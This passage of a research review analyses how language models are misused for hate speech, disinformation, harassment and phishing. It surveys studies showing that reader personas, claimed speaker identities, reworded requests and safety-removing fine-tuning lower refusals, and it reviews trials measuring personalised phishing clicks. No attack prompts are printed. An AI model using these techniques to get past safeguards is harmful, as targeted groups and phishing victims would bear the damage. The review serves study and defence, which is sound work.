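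In tests covering many groups, a hate detector trained on PersonaHate texts about only one group scored less than 2 points below one trained on texts about all 34. Both used 2,000 training examples from all eight models. Hateful texts about different groups must therefore have a lot in common. They could still differ in ways that matter to an attacker, since a detector can learn to recognise contempt regardless of the particular accusation.

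#### Specificity in human writing

Hate written by people varies more clearly with its target. Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, trained detectors on posts and comments attacking one group and tested them on hate against others. F1 scores often fell from over 70 to under 40. The words most typical of hate against Jews included references to the Holocaust, while those for Muslims and Arabs included references to terrorism, and those for LGBTQ+ people included references to disputes about toilets. Detectors transferred better between groups of the same kind, such as two ethnic groups, than from race or religion to gender and sexuality.

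This is weaker evidence of specificity than it looks, because most of the typical words were names and slurs. A detector that had mainly learned those words would fail on a new group even if the accusations were identical. The comparison with PersonaHate is also inexact, because the two studies used different detectors and tests.

Models have group-specific material to draw on. *StereoTales* (2026) examined open-ended output from 23 models without jailbreaking them and found that a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Twelve models, for example, linked Jewish people with financial professions. Associations that so many models share are probably familiar, so an attacker who names only the group may get text that is specific to it but tells the attacker nothing new.

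*Quantifying Stereotypes in Language* (2024) scored comments for how stereotyped they were. Hateful comments scored higher than others, and the scores differed by target. Such a score would not show whether a text was aimed at the chosen target either, since people apply the same stereotypes to many groups.

#### A test that would measure it

No published study appears to have measured how much of the hateful text from jailbroken models depends on its target. The existing collections would be enough to start. Researchers could take hateful texts about ten groups, remove every name, slur and other word that identifies the group directly, and ask readers to guess the target from the list of ten. If the texts were generic, the readers would be right about 10 per cent of the time. Suppose that readers always recognise a specific text and guess at random on the rest. With k groups and a proportion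 a of correct guesses, the specific share is

s = (a − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

If readers identified 28 per cent of the targets, s would be (0.28 − 0.10) / 0.90 = 0.20, the value assumed in the invented example of an attacker's yield.

A correct guess would not quite prove that a text is specific to its target, because the text might hint at one group and still work against another. A second set of readers could see each text with either its original target or a different one filled in, without knowing which, and rate how much sense it makes and how hurtful it is. The ratings would also show how much less hurtful a text becomes when its target changes. This matters because when Khorramrouz and Levy had a model redirect abuse, some of it became milder. The replacement groups should include some similar to the original, since a text about refugees may fit immigrants perfectly but make no sense for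 atheists.

Human-written hate should go through the same procedure, because people also write generic abuse. If 20 per cent of the model-written text were specific to its target, that would be close to the human level if people scored 25 per cent, but far below it if they scored 80. The researchers would also need to report each jailbreak separately, because a prompt that demands constant swearing may fill the text with insults that could apply to anyone.

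## Experiments that add details about the speaker, the audience or the victim

An attacker who keeps getting generic abuse from a jailbroken model can add details to the request about the supposed speaker, the audience or the victim. These details can make the text more specific. In the invented example of an attacker's yield, added context changed only the specific share. In practice it often changes the compliance rate too, though not always in the attacker's favour.

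Most of the experiments concern disinformation, meaning false stories spread on purpose, and give the model details about the audience. The tailoring scores in these studies show how well models use those details, but they don't measure specificity, because a story can suit its readers closely without being specific to a target.

### Describing the reader

In *Evaluation of LLM Vulnerabilities to Being Misused for Personalized Disinformation Generation* (2024), Zugecova, Macko and colleagues asked six models for news articles supporting six false stories, three about health and three about politics. Some requests mentioned no readers, some named a group of readers, and some also described the group. The seven groups were students, parents, seniors, rural residents, urban residents, European conservatives and European liberals. The researchers left out religious groups and marginalised minorities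 for ethical reasons. They collected 2,268 texts.

Three language models rated how well each article addressed its intended readers, from 0 for no tailoring to 3 for good tailoring. Except for Falcon, an older model, the models that wrote the articles mostly tailored them well when they didn't refuse. Describing the group led to better tailoring than only naming it. Articles for European conservatives scored highest, and those for students and urban residents scored lowest. Five of the researchers also rated 109 of the texts, and their average ratings correlated fairly strongly (0.76) with the machine ratings. People and machines agreed much better on whether an article was tailored at all than on how well it was tailored.

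Requests for tailored text also drew fewer refusals. Zugecova and colleagues report refusal rates of 5.2 per cent when the request mentioned no readers, 4.5 per cent when it named a group and 3.5 per cent when it described one. These appear to be shares of all 2,268 texts, although each kind of request produced only a third of them. If so, the actual rates for the three kinds of request were about 16, 14 and 11 per cent.

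Most of that fall comes from one model, Google's Gemma 2 27B. Going by the published counts, it produced more than four fifths of the refusals, and its refusal rate fell from about 77 per cent when the prompt specified no reader to 60 per cent when it did. Most of the other models refused so rarely that tailoring could hardly lower their refusal rates. The experiment used only six stories, so the result might also depend on how Gemma handles a few topics.

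A much larger study, *A Multilingual, Large-Scale Study of the Interplay between LLM Safeguards, Personalisation* (Leite, Arora and colleagues, 2025), found a similar effect in seven of eight models. It used 324 false stories and 150 reader personas, each combining one of six countries, five generations and five political orientations. The models wrote almost 1.6 million texts in English, Russian, Portuguese and Hindi. In the table, the compliance rate is the percentage of well-formed answers that gave the false article without any disclaimer. The tailoring score is the average percentage of the three persona attributes that a language model could recognise in the text.

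| Model | Compliance, no reader described | Compliance, reader described | Tailoring score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 97.99 | 98.77 | 91.33 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 89.56 | 93.71 | 41.00 |
| Mistral Nemo | 87.55 | 95.98 | 57.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.57 | 93.78 | 60.61 |
| GPT-4o | 83.87 | 87.72 | 85.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 76.09 | 74.73 | 43.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.54 | 63.62 | 44.87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 52.36 | 53.26 | 71.84 |

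With a persona, overall compliance rose from 78.22 to 82.19 per cent. The change was largest in English, where compliance rose from 75.64 to 83.45 per cent, but in Hindi it rose by only 0.11 points. English had the lowest compliance rate of the four languages without a persona and the second highest, after Portuguese, with one.

These increases save an attacker very little work. On average, one article took about 1.28 requests without a persona and 1.22 with one. Even with Gemma, the number fell only from about 1.9 to 1.6. The compliance rates leave out malformed answers, which made up 24.9 per cent of Qwen's tailored output and 30.1 per cent of Vicuna's. If those answers are counted as failures, Qwen produced a tailored article without a disclaimer about 70 per cent of the time, rather than 94 per cent.

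#### How well the text fits the reader

A model that complies readily may still tailor its text poorly. Claude complied only about half the time, but its articles fitted the persona better than those of any open model. Vicuna rarely refused but tailored poorly. An attacker who wants tailored text would therefore get much worse results by choosing a model only because it complies.

Models tailored articles most successfully to the reader's country and least successfully to the reader's generation. Mistral's articles reflected the country 93.1 per cent of the time, political orientation 50.1 per cent and generation 30.3 per cent. The high country scores are less impressive because the requests asked for explicit references to nationality. Tailoring also varied by language, with GPT-4o scoring 95.68 overall in English but 66.14 in Hindi.

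All these scores are rough. When two people independently judged whether a text was tailored, their agreement (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.10 in Hindi to 0.48 in Portuguese. The automated judge had an average F1 score of 0.68 against the final human labels, and did worst on country, the attribute on which the models seemed to do best. People labelled 120 of the 270 fluent articles in their sample (44 per cent) as personalised. The automated scores average about 62 per cent, although the two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

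Tailoring also changed the rhetoric. Leite and colleagues used automatic classifiers to compare untailored articles with those that the judge had marked as tailored. The average number of different persuasion techniques per article rose from 3.01 to 4.28, and the average number of named people, places and organisations from 1.51 to 2.05. In English, articles for baby boomers used many more words about memory, and those for Generation Z used more internet slang. Trials with human readers would be needed to find out whether these changes persuade anyone.

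The published increases in persuasion techniques in texts tailored to Indian and Brazilian readers, 83 and 66 per cent, are probably unreliable. They come from comparing texts in Hindi and Portuguese with an average for untailored texts in all four languages, so some of the difference could come from the language or from how the classifier handles it.

The three commercial models produced 583,200 answers to tailored requests for about $2,850, or roughly half a cent each, so an attacker can easily afford a separate version for each type of reader. This supports the argument by Carlini and colleagues that language models weaken the trade-off between reaching many people and tailoring content to each of them, at least when the tailoring uses a few demographic labels. The result is weaker evidence about attacks that need private information.

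#### Smaller languages

*Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities* (Macko, 2026) tested 16 open models in ten languages, mostly Central European, using the six false stories from the 2024 study. Half the requests asked for a text supporting the story and half for one opposing it. Each text was meant for one of three social media platforms and addressed European conservatives, urban residents or nobody in particular.

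The models tailored text best in English, with an average rating of 1.52 out of 3, followed by German at 0.99. Estonian came last at 0.60. The models also refused most often in English, at 19 per cent, compared with 5 per cent in Hungarian. Their poor command of smaller languages therefore protected readers of those languages more than refusals did. That protection probably won't last, since Gemma 3 27B averaged at least 1.9 in every language.

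Macko doesn't compare refusals with and without a target group, so the study can't confirm that tailoring lowers them. Refusals did vary widely between models. Llama 3.1 70B refused 32 per cent of the time, but Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size, refused only 1 per cent. That difference is much larger than the effect of any reader description in these studies.

### Changing the country in a false story

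*To Lie or Not to Lie?* (Khan, Dogan and colleagues, 2026) varied whom the story was about rather than who would read it. The researchers collected claims that fact-checkers in eight regions had found false and turned them into 440 templates with blanks for countries, cities, politicians and other names. They filled in the blanks for countries around the world, which makes this a swapped-target test for disinformation.

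Llama 3.3 70B wrote the English article 65.6 per cent of the time when the story concerned the United States, 65.9 per cent for the United Kingdom, 82.0 per cent for Yemen and 83.3 per cent for Eswatini. Compliance tended to be higher for countries with a lower Human Development Index, the United Nations' combined measure of health, education and income. The correlation was −0.355, so the index accounts for only about 13 per cent of the variation between countries.

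Khorramrouz and Levy found nearly the opposite when they asked models for abuse. Americans had little protection, and Llama refused unusually often when the targets were Ethiopians. A model may therefore often refuse to insult people from a poor country but rarely refuse to write a false news story about that country. An attacker who wants to damage the country's reputation could ask for the false story.

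Compliance also depended on the language of the request. When Khan and colleagues used the original claims from Nigeria, Llama complied 69 per cent of the time in English, 88 per cent in Urdu and 100 per cent in Nepali. With the claims from Cameroon, GPT-4o complied 77 per cent of the time in English and 100 per cent in Urdu. The claims were the same in each language, so their content doesn't explain these differences.

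Filling in blanks automatically can turn a false claim into a true one. Two of the researchers checked 50 filled-in requests and found only two whose claims could count as true. The automated judge that scored the worldwide results was right about 90 per cent of the time. Neither problem seems large enough to produce an 18-point gap, unless the judge made very different mistakes about different countries.

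### Saying who is speaking

In PersonaHate, detailed descriptions of an imagined speaker sharply lowered refusals. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested a smaller change, naming only the speaker's group. The researchers wrote 80 requests for jokes, half good-natured and half openly hostile. Each request named a speaker and a target from a list of 33 identities, in categories such as race, religion, disability and wealth. They also sent every request without naming a speaker.

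Let RR(A→B) be the refusal rate when a speaker from group A jokes about group B, and RR(B) the rate when the request names no speaker. Then

speaker effect = RR(A→B) − RR(B)

A negative value means naming the speaker made the model refuse less often. Any answer that didn't provide the requested joke counts as a refusal here, even if it offered a milder joke instead.

The study's headline figure is a different measure. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused jokes by wealthy people about poor people 67.5 percentage points more often than the reverse. Kim and colleagues describe this as stricter treatment of privileged speakers, but swapping the two roles changes the target as well as the speaker. The gap consists of two parts:

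gap = [RR(poor) − RR(wealthy)] + [speaker effect of wealthy→poor − speaker effect of poor→wealthy]

Neither speaker effect was statistically significant in any of the five models, so most of the gap probably reflects stronger protection for poor people as targets, whoever is speaking. Ordinary swapped-target tests already measure this kind of difference.

When the speaker and target belonged to the same group, naming the speaker often lowered refusals by 20 points or more in Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, DeepSeek's reasoning model and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For fat speakers joking about fat people, refusals fell by 45 points in both GPT-4o and DeepSeek. The effects were mostly much smaller in Grok 4, which Kim and colleagues had included because its developer trained it with fewer restrictions.

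The results showed little sign of a general speaker effect when the speaker and target belonged to different groups. Of the 440 combinations of model, speaker and target, 36 showed a significant speaker effect, compared with about 22 expected by chance. A few effects were probably real. DeepSeek refused 30 percentage points less often when a blind speaker joked about able-bodied people, and Claude refused 20 percentage points more often when a straight speaker joked about bisexual people.

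A model cannot check who is asking. A joke that is harmless among friends who share an identity may be abusive when an outsider posts it, so an attacker could benefit from falsely claiming to share that identity. The size of this benefit is hard to estimate because the published rates combine friendly and hostile requests. The study also didn't measure how hurtful the jokes were, and jokes from an insider may well be milder.

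### Describing one victim

Few tests concern harm aimed at one described person. AgentHarm, a benchmark by Davies and others for misuse of models that carry out multi-step tasks, includes harassment as one of 11 kinds of harm. The Online Harassment Agentic Benchmark tests this more closely by having one copy of a model harass another that plays the victim. In *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents*, Padhi, Lu and colleagues (2025) ran these conversations for up to ten turns with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

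The researchers weakened the safeguards by fine-tuning the models on harassing conversations. The table shows percentages for each model before and after fine-tuning, when the model was given only its assigned role and goal. One conversation can contain several kinds of abuse.

| Outcome | Llama before | Llama after | Gemini before | Gemini after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment succeeded | 63.81 | 96.89 | 39.43 | 99.43 |
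| Refusal | 10.57 | 1.09 | 24.68 | 5.19 |
| Insults | 50.59 | 87.07 | 26.55 | 94.90 |
| Flaming (hostile outbursts) | 38.80 | 81.30 | 15.71 | 93.71 |
| Threats or blackmail | 3.61 | 12.28 | 12.18 | 51.71 |
| Abuse about race, culture or sexuality | 8.80 | 41.10 | 5.52 | 21.00 |
| Attacks on intelligence | 14.55 | 32.23 | 11.79 | 17.19 |

In the paper's abstract, Gemini's success rate rises only slightly, from 98.46 to 99.33 per cent. Both figures come from runs in which the harasser also had instructions to plan its moves, and planning had already defeated most of the safeguards. In runs without these instructions, the rate rose by 60 percentage points.

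Insults were the most common kind of abuse both before and after fine-tuning. Flaming came second, except in Gemini before fine-tuning, where cursing and exclusion were more common. Padhi and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on preventing sexual and racial abuse and put fewer restrictions on ordinary verbal aggression, but they didn't test this. In Llama, abuse about race, culture or sexuality rose almost fivefold after fine-tuning, whereas insults rose by less than three quarters. A simpler possibility is that insults are common because they require no knowledge of the victim. The models may also have learned to insult people from the fine-tuning data, which consisted of harassment.

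Earlier conversation can weaken safeguards too, even if it contains nothing about the victim. When the researchers gave Gemini an abusive dialogue from their own collection as a "memory", its success rate rose from 39.43 to 99.57 per cent. Llama's rate barely changed, from 63.81 to 64.19 per cent. Telling the models to plan also helped Gemini harass its victim but slightly hindered Llama.

#### Results with and without personal details

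The only comparison of conversations with and without personas comes from an earlier stage of the same project. To produce starting material, Padhi and colleagues had Dolphin3, a fine-tuned version of Llama, write harassing conversations based on real social media posts. Some versions included personas for the harasser and the victim. A language model then rated the conversations on a scale from −2 to 2.

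Adding personas made the harassment slightly less severe. The average severity rating fell from 0.78 to 0.63 for conversations based on Twitter posts and from 0.28 to 0.13 for those based on Instagram. Ratings for realism and plausibility barely changed, but they were already above 1.8 without personas and had little room to rise. None of the ratings measured whether the abuse used the victim's details. The personas described both people, so the comparison also can't isolate the effect of information about the victim.

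There is very little evidence that personal details make harassment worse. A fair test would need an invented victim with a job, a family and a history, and would compare abuse written with and without those details. Readers would also have to judge whether the abuse would still work against somebody else. Severity ratings alone could be misleading, because a calm message that mentions the school a victim's children attend may be much more frightening than a string of obscenities.

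Some tests of false news involve named people, but mostly well-known ones. In the study by Leite and colleagues, 54.80 per cent of requests mentioning Volodymyr Zelensky drew refusals, as did 46.55 per cent of those mentioning Bernie Sanders. Training data contains a good deal about such people, so these results are a poor guide to how a model would respond to requests about a private individual described only in the attacker's prompt.

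### Why a description of the reader might lower refusals

None of the disinformation studies identified why adding a persona can lower refusals. A persona makes the request longer, and the extra text might make the harmful part less prominent. Zugecova and colleagues mention prompt length as a possible confounder but didn't control for it. In their study, describing the group lowered refusals more than naming it did, which is consistent with this explanation but also with many others.

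The length of the requests does not, by itself, explain the results of Leite and colleagues well. They added the same instructions to every request and changed only the persona's details. If longer requests were enough to reduce refusals, compliance should have risen in Hindi as well as in English, and Llama's compliance should not have fallen. Compliance in Hindi started at only about 80 per cent, so it had room to rise.

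A request to tailor content may instead resemble legitimate work. Advertisers, charities and health services all adapt messages to particular readers, and a model has probably seen many harmless requests of this kind in training. This explanation seems plausible, but none of these studies tested it. A test could compare the persona with other additions of the same length, some resembling professional writing tasks and some irrelevant. MiJaBench found that the choice of story setting made almost no difference, but every prompt had a setting, so it doesn't show what happens when an attacker adds one.

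When asked for a false story, the model may refuse a claim about the United States because it can identify the claim as false, but accept the same claim about Eswatini because it has too little information about the country to do so. The link with the Human Development Index offers some support for this explanation, since Khan and colleagues use the index as a stand-in for how much a country appears online. They found no significant link between compliance in each language and that language's share of a large collection of web text, but with only eight languages, they could easily have missed a real one. Asking the model whether each claim was true would have been a more direct test, but nobody did this.

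#### Identity as a sign of intent

The best-tested explanation concerns the speaker's identity. Kim and colleagues gave models already written jokes and asked whether the speaker meant harm, changing only the identities of the speaker and listener. For jokes that mentioned no group, models labelled the speaker's intent malicious 46.2 per cent of the time when an able-bodied person spoke to a disabled person, and 21.4 per cent when the roles were reversed.

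The effect was larger when the joke attacked a third group. Models judged jokes about Chinese people malicious 73.1 per cent of the time when a white person told them to a Black person, and 44.3 per cent when a Black person told them to a white person. The jokes and their target were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the identities of the speaker and listener. Models rarely said they were uncertain, though they had the option.

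These results show that identity affects how a model judges intent, but not that the judgement causes a refusal. Grok's results give reason to doubt that it does, because its judgements of intent were about as uneven as GPT-4o's, but its refusal rates differed much less when speaker and target were swapped. However, the two tests used different versions of Grok 4. A model can apparently associate some speakers with malice without refusing their requests, and safety training may determine whether the association affects refusals.

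Zhong and Li found that a compliant persona can suppress refusal inside a model, which suggests another mechanism. This mechanism best fits cases where the model speaks as a character, as in PersonaHate. It may not apply when a request only describes the intended reader, because the model then has no new role to adopt.

### Details that make refusals more likely

In the study by Leite and colleagues, only Llama 3 8B complied less often when the request described a reader, and its rate fell by just 1.4 percentage points. Some details had larger effects. Every model except Mistral refused more often when asked for text in Russian than in other languages, and all of Grok-2's few refusals of tailored requests were for Russian text.

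Refusals also varied with the subject of the story, and were most common for religion, health or crime and least common for justice or the economy. Famous names seemed to raise refusals too, but it is hard to separate the effect of a name from that of the story around it. Requests mentioning Zelensky, Adolf Hitler or Nazism all had exactly the same refusal rate, probably because the three appeared together in the same false stories. An attacker who adds real names and events to make a text more convincing may therefore get more refusals than one who describes only the readers.

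Evidence about the claim itself can have a strong effect. Khan and colleagues built a system that searched the web for each claim and passed the claim to the writing model only if the results supported it. The system lowered the rate of false articles by as much as 53 per cent, though it worked less well in languages with little reliable material online. It also blocked many true stories, apparently because it couldn't confirm them.

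Because a search would find little about a private person, such a system might stop a false accusation against them, but it would probably stop a true report about them too. It would not help against insults or most threats, which contain no factual claim to check.

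## Trials that measure the effect of tailored text on people

A model can tailor a false story to a reader's country and politics for about half a cent, but an attacker gains from this only if the story changes what the reader believes or does. Trials with human participants have measured how far arguments shift people's opinions and how often people click links in deceptive emails. Adding personal details increases the shift in opinion very little but increases clicks a good deal.

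### A small trial of personalised debates

*Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) tested GPT-4o mini on 33 people. Each person had six exchanges on subjects such as space tourism and lab-grown meat, chosen because few people have fixed views on them. Four were three-round debates with the model, and in the other two the participant only read a short argument. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7 before and after each exchange.

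In the personalised debates, the model received the participant's age, gender, profession, education, country and scores on five personality traits. In another kind, it was allowed to invent statistics. The "mixed" debates combined both methods. One copy of the model suggested how to appeal to the participant, a second supplied matching statistics, and a third wrote the reply. The table gives the results with 95 per cent intervals.

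| Exchange | Average shift towards the intended side | Participants who shifted that way |
|---|---|---|
| Plain debate | 0.78 ± 0.46 | 42.7% ± 17.1 |
| Debate with invented statistics | 0.82 ± 0.45 | 43.5% ± 16.9 |
| Personalised debate | 0.48 ± 0.47 | 34.0% ± 16.9 |
| Mixed debate | 1.15 ± 0.45 | 51.0% ± 17.0 |
| Argument written by a person | 0.83 ± 0.46 | 32.1% ± 16.3 |
| Argument written by the model | 0.72 ± 0.46 | 45.9% ± 17.1 |

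The paper's headline result compares the 51 per cent for mixed debates with the 32 per cent for human-written arguments, but the two differ in author, format and strategy. Comparing the personalised debates with the plain ones isolates the effect of personalisation, and the personalised debates did worse by about three people. None of the differences between types of exchange was statistically significant.

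Timm and colleagues noticed that the model spent much of its reply in the personalised debates sympathising with the participant and restating their view, which left less room for argument. They can't tell whether the mixed debates did better because of the tailored statistics or because three copies of the model conferred. Invented statistics alone made almost no difference.

Even the plain debates were partly personalised, because the model always received the participant's starting opinion and a short explanation of it. This information may well be more useful for changing someone's mind than their age or profession.

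### Larger trials of political persuasion

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 900 people debated US political and social questions for about ten minutes, against either another person or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Each of the four combinations of opponent type and access to this information had 150 debates.

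The trial's best-known figure is that personalised GPT-4 raised the odds of a participant agreeing more with their opponent by 81.2 per cent (95 per cent interval 26.0 to 160.7). The comparison arm was a human opponent without personal details, so the figure includes the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. GPT-4 without personal details raised the odds by 21.9 per cent (−16.2 to 77.3). The effect of the details themselves is the ratio of the two:

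1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.487

This is an increase of 48.7 per cent. The original paper reported the difference as significant (p = 0.04). In an *Author Correction* (September 2026), Salvi and colleagues reported a calculation error, revised the p-value to 0.07, with an interval from −2.9 to 127.6 per cent, and advised caution in attributing the difference to personalisation. On the logarithmic scale, where the two effects add up, the personal details account for about two thirds of personalised GPT-4's advantage over a human opponent, but the interval is wide enough that they could account for none of it or all of it.

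*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) appeared a month after the correction but still gives the older reading, citing the 81.2 per cent figure as confirmation that personalisation is decisive.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, in which 76,977 adults in the UK took part in experiments with 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 and compared participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Without personalisation, the models shifted opinion by 8.5 points. Personalisation added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64), or about 5 per cent of the combined effect.

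Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds of personalisation. They gave the model the participant's opinion and reasons, trained it on conversations accompanied by personal data, or used a second model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that participant. None of these methods added more than one point. The first method uses the same information that Timm and colleagues gave the model in every debate.

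Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence helped much more than personalisation did, adding 2.29 points (1.84 to 2.75) to the effect of a basic instruction to be persuasive. Across the instructions, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.30 points, so personalisation had about the same effect as one or two more claims. Many of the claims were false, but that doesn't seem to have made them more persuasive. When the researchers told Llama 3.1 405B to use fabricated information, its effect fell by 0.73 points, which was not statistically significant. The small trial's result for invented statistics fits this, though Hackenburg and colleagues did not test fabrications tailored to each reader.

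Tailoring an argument can help only if different people respond to different arguments. The small gain from tailoring suggests that, for political issues in the UK, the best case for a policy is roughly the same for everyone.

Other evidence is more favourable to personalisation. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports several experiments in marketing, health and politics in which ChatGPT's messages influenced people when the messages matched the reader's personality or moral outlook. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed, with some large studies finding little advantage over strong generic prompts. The quality of the generic version matters a lot, because a tailored message can beat a poor generic one just by being better written.

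*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* suggested that personalisation could help more in a dialogue than in a single message, but when Hackenburg and colleagues tested dialogues, the gain from personalisation was still small. Dialogue itself helped more than personalisation did. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and over a third of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

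### Clicks on personalised phishing emails

Phishing emails are meant to trick people into opening a link or giving away information, and spear phishing emails target a particular person. *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023) reports an early trial with 112 people. In it, 30 to 44 per cent clicked on emails written by GPT, compared with 69 to 79 per cent for emails that people wrote using a set of persuasion guidelines.

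Three later trials also sent real emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) recruited 101 people, mostly through universities, who expected targeted marketing emails. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) ran a field experiment with 7,741 people as part of a university's security training. *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025) emailed text from jailbroken models to 108 older volunteers in California.

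| Trial | Email | Information about the recipient | Clicked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heiding and colleagues | Adapted spam | University connection | 12% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Written by experts | University connection | 54% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Written by AI | Online profile, including work and interests | 54% |
| Heiding and colleagues | Written by AI, checked by a person | The same | 56% |
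| Czybik and colleagues | Generic | None about the individual | 3.9% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Personalised by AI | Web pages found from the email address | 10.0% |
| Czybik and colleagues | Personalised by hand | Details about the individual | 24.2% |
| Heiding and Lermen | Written by jailbroken AI | Age group | 11% |

In the first trial, the spam and the AI emails differed in much more than personalisation, so the gap between their click rates doesn't isolate its effect. The trial is still often read as proof that personalised AI phishing works several times better than ordinary phishing. The experts wrote one email about research opportunities and sent it to everybody in their group, and it did as well as AI emails built around each person's work. With about 25 people in each group, the click rates are uncertain by roughly 20 percentage points either way, so the trial could easily have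 missed a moderate benefit from individual tailoring. Heiding and colleagues expect a single email to work less well on a more varied audience. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates.

The university trial gives much better evidence of a benefit. People wrote some of its generic emails and language models wrote the others, with click rates of 4.1 and 3.7 per cent respectively, according to the blog of Phishing Tackle, a security company. Since it made so little difference whether a person or a model wrote the email, the rise to 10.0 per cent for AI-personalised emails probably comes from the personal details. If so, personalisation accounted for about 60 per cent of the clicks on those emails, compared with 5 per cent of the opinion change in the trial by Hackenburg and colleagues. Czybik and colleagues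 put the cost of personalisation at about $0.03 per email, or roughly 50 cents for each additional click.

*AI Goes Phishing*, a statement from BIFOLD, the research institute behind the study, gives the improvement as a factor of 2.4, while the paper gives 2.74. The two figures probably use different baselines, since the two generic click rates produce factors of about 2.4 and 2.7.

Emails personalised by hand worked even better, so manual effort still has an advantage over automation, at least with the locally run open models in this trial. Phishing Tackle reports that only 100 people received the hand-personalised emails, so the true click rate is somewhere between about 16 and 33 per cent. People with a low to medium amount of public information about them clicked most often, so having more information was not always better.

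In the trial with older people, 12 of the 108 volunteers clicked on at least one email. Heiding and Lermen sent 268 emails, so about 4.5 per cent of the emails succeeded. That is close to the rate for generic emails in the university trial, but the participants and procedures were too different for a firm comparison. The result shows that text from jailbroken models can deceive people in the group it was written for. Because the trial had no comparison arm, it doesn't show whether writing for that group made the text more effective.

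### How much personal detail helps

Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, varied the amount of personal information in small steps. They showed 180 working adults in the US simulated phishing emails from GPT-4o and asked what they would do with each one. Participants had supplied the personal details themselves and knew that the emails were phishing. The share who said they would open the link was 31.9 per cent when the email referred only to their workplace and 36.4 per cent when it could also use their name and job title. Adding their responsibilities made almost no difference (36.3 per cent), but adding a colleague's name and a shared project raised the share to 43.0 per cent.

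The odds of choosing to open the link were 2.29 times as high (1.52 to 3.43) for the most detailed emails as for the least detailed. Mentioning the colleague seems to account for most of this increase. Of the most detailed emails, 300 mentioned the colleague, and recipients intended to click in 47.3 per cent of those cases. The published figures imply a rate of only about 21 per cent for the other 58, lower than for emails that named just the workplace. Whether an email mentioned the colleague was left to the model, so the emails that did may also have differed in other ways.

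Personal details also sometimes backfired. About a third of participants' comments on them were negative, mostly because a detail was wrong or vague. One participant, for example, received an email about lesson plans but never used any. An attacker who relies on web searches will make more of these mistakes than Francia and colleagues, who got their information from the recipients themselves. In the 2024 trial, the automated search produced an accurate and useful profile for 88 per cent of people and described the wrong person for 4 per cent.

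An organisation that depends on reports from staff may also take longer to notice and respond to a personalised campaign. Among participants who would not have opened the link, the share who would have reported the email fell from 37 per cent for the least detailed version to 28 per cent for the most detailed, and more chose to delete it.

Smaller studies provide less evidence about the benefit of tailoring. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants found AI-written emails less suspicious when they seemed more personalised (a correlation of −0.49), but this result was based on ratings instead of clicks. *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks* (2024) compared personalised text messages written by GPT-4 and by students. The 25 participants said they would click on 28 per cent of GPT-4's messages and 21 per cent of the students' messages. This difference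 is uncertain, and the study included no generic messages for comparison.

One possible explanation for the contrast between phishing and political persuasion is that personal details work mainly as evidence of who is writing. An email that mentions a real colleague and a real project seems to come from someone who knows the recipient. Knowing a voter's age or employment status doesn't make an argument about taxes more credible in the same way. None of the trials tested this explanation directly, and they also differ in the kind of information used, since the persuasion trials relied mostly on demographic labels and stated opinions. If the explanation is right, personal details should help an attacker most with impersonation and fraud against a named person, and much less with propaganda that turns an audience against a group.

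### Ordinary models and consenting participants

Most of these trials did not need a jailbreak. Salvi and colleagues used ordinary GPT-4, and Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to persuade. Heiding and colleagues met refusals in 2024 when they asked openly for phishing emails, but rewording the request usually avoided the refusals. They note that a good phishing email may differ from a legitimate one only in the sender's intention, which leaves a model with little basis for refusing. For this kind of harm, a jailbreak may therefore add little to what an attacker can already get.

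Unlike the other persuasion trials, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) tested a model from which further training had removed nearly all safeguards. In its first study, 1,092 people talked to this version of GPT-4o, which followed instructions to argue for a conspiracy theory 97 per cent of the time and increased belief in the theory. But in one conversation the paper describes, standard GPT-4o also followed an instruction to argue for a conspiracy theory and invented evidence for it, so removing the safeguards may not have been necessary.

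Volunteers also differ from victims in ways that can distort results in either direction. People who expect emails from a study they signed up for may click more readily than usual, which could help explain why even the adapted spam in the 2024 trial had a click rate of 12 per cent. BIFOLD argues that the university trial understates the danger, because its participants knew about the study and had received security training. None of these trials measured whether people who clicked would have gone on to lose money.

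A click on a phishing email is a step towards harming the target, but the persuasion trials measured whether readers moved towards a political position or a conspiracy theory. Those shifts don't show whether readers would treat any group or person worse.

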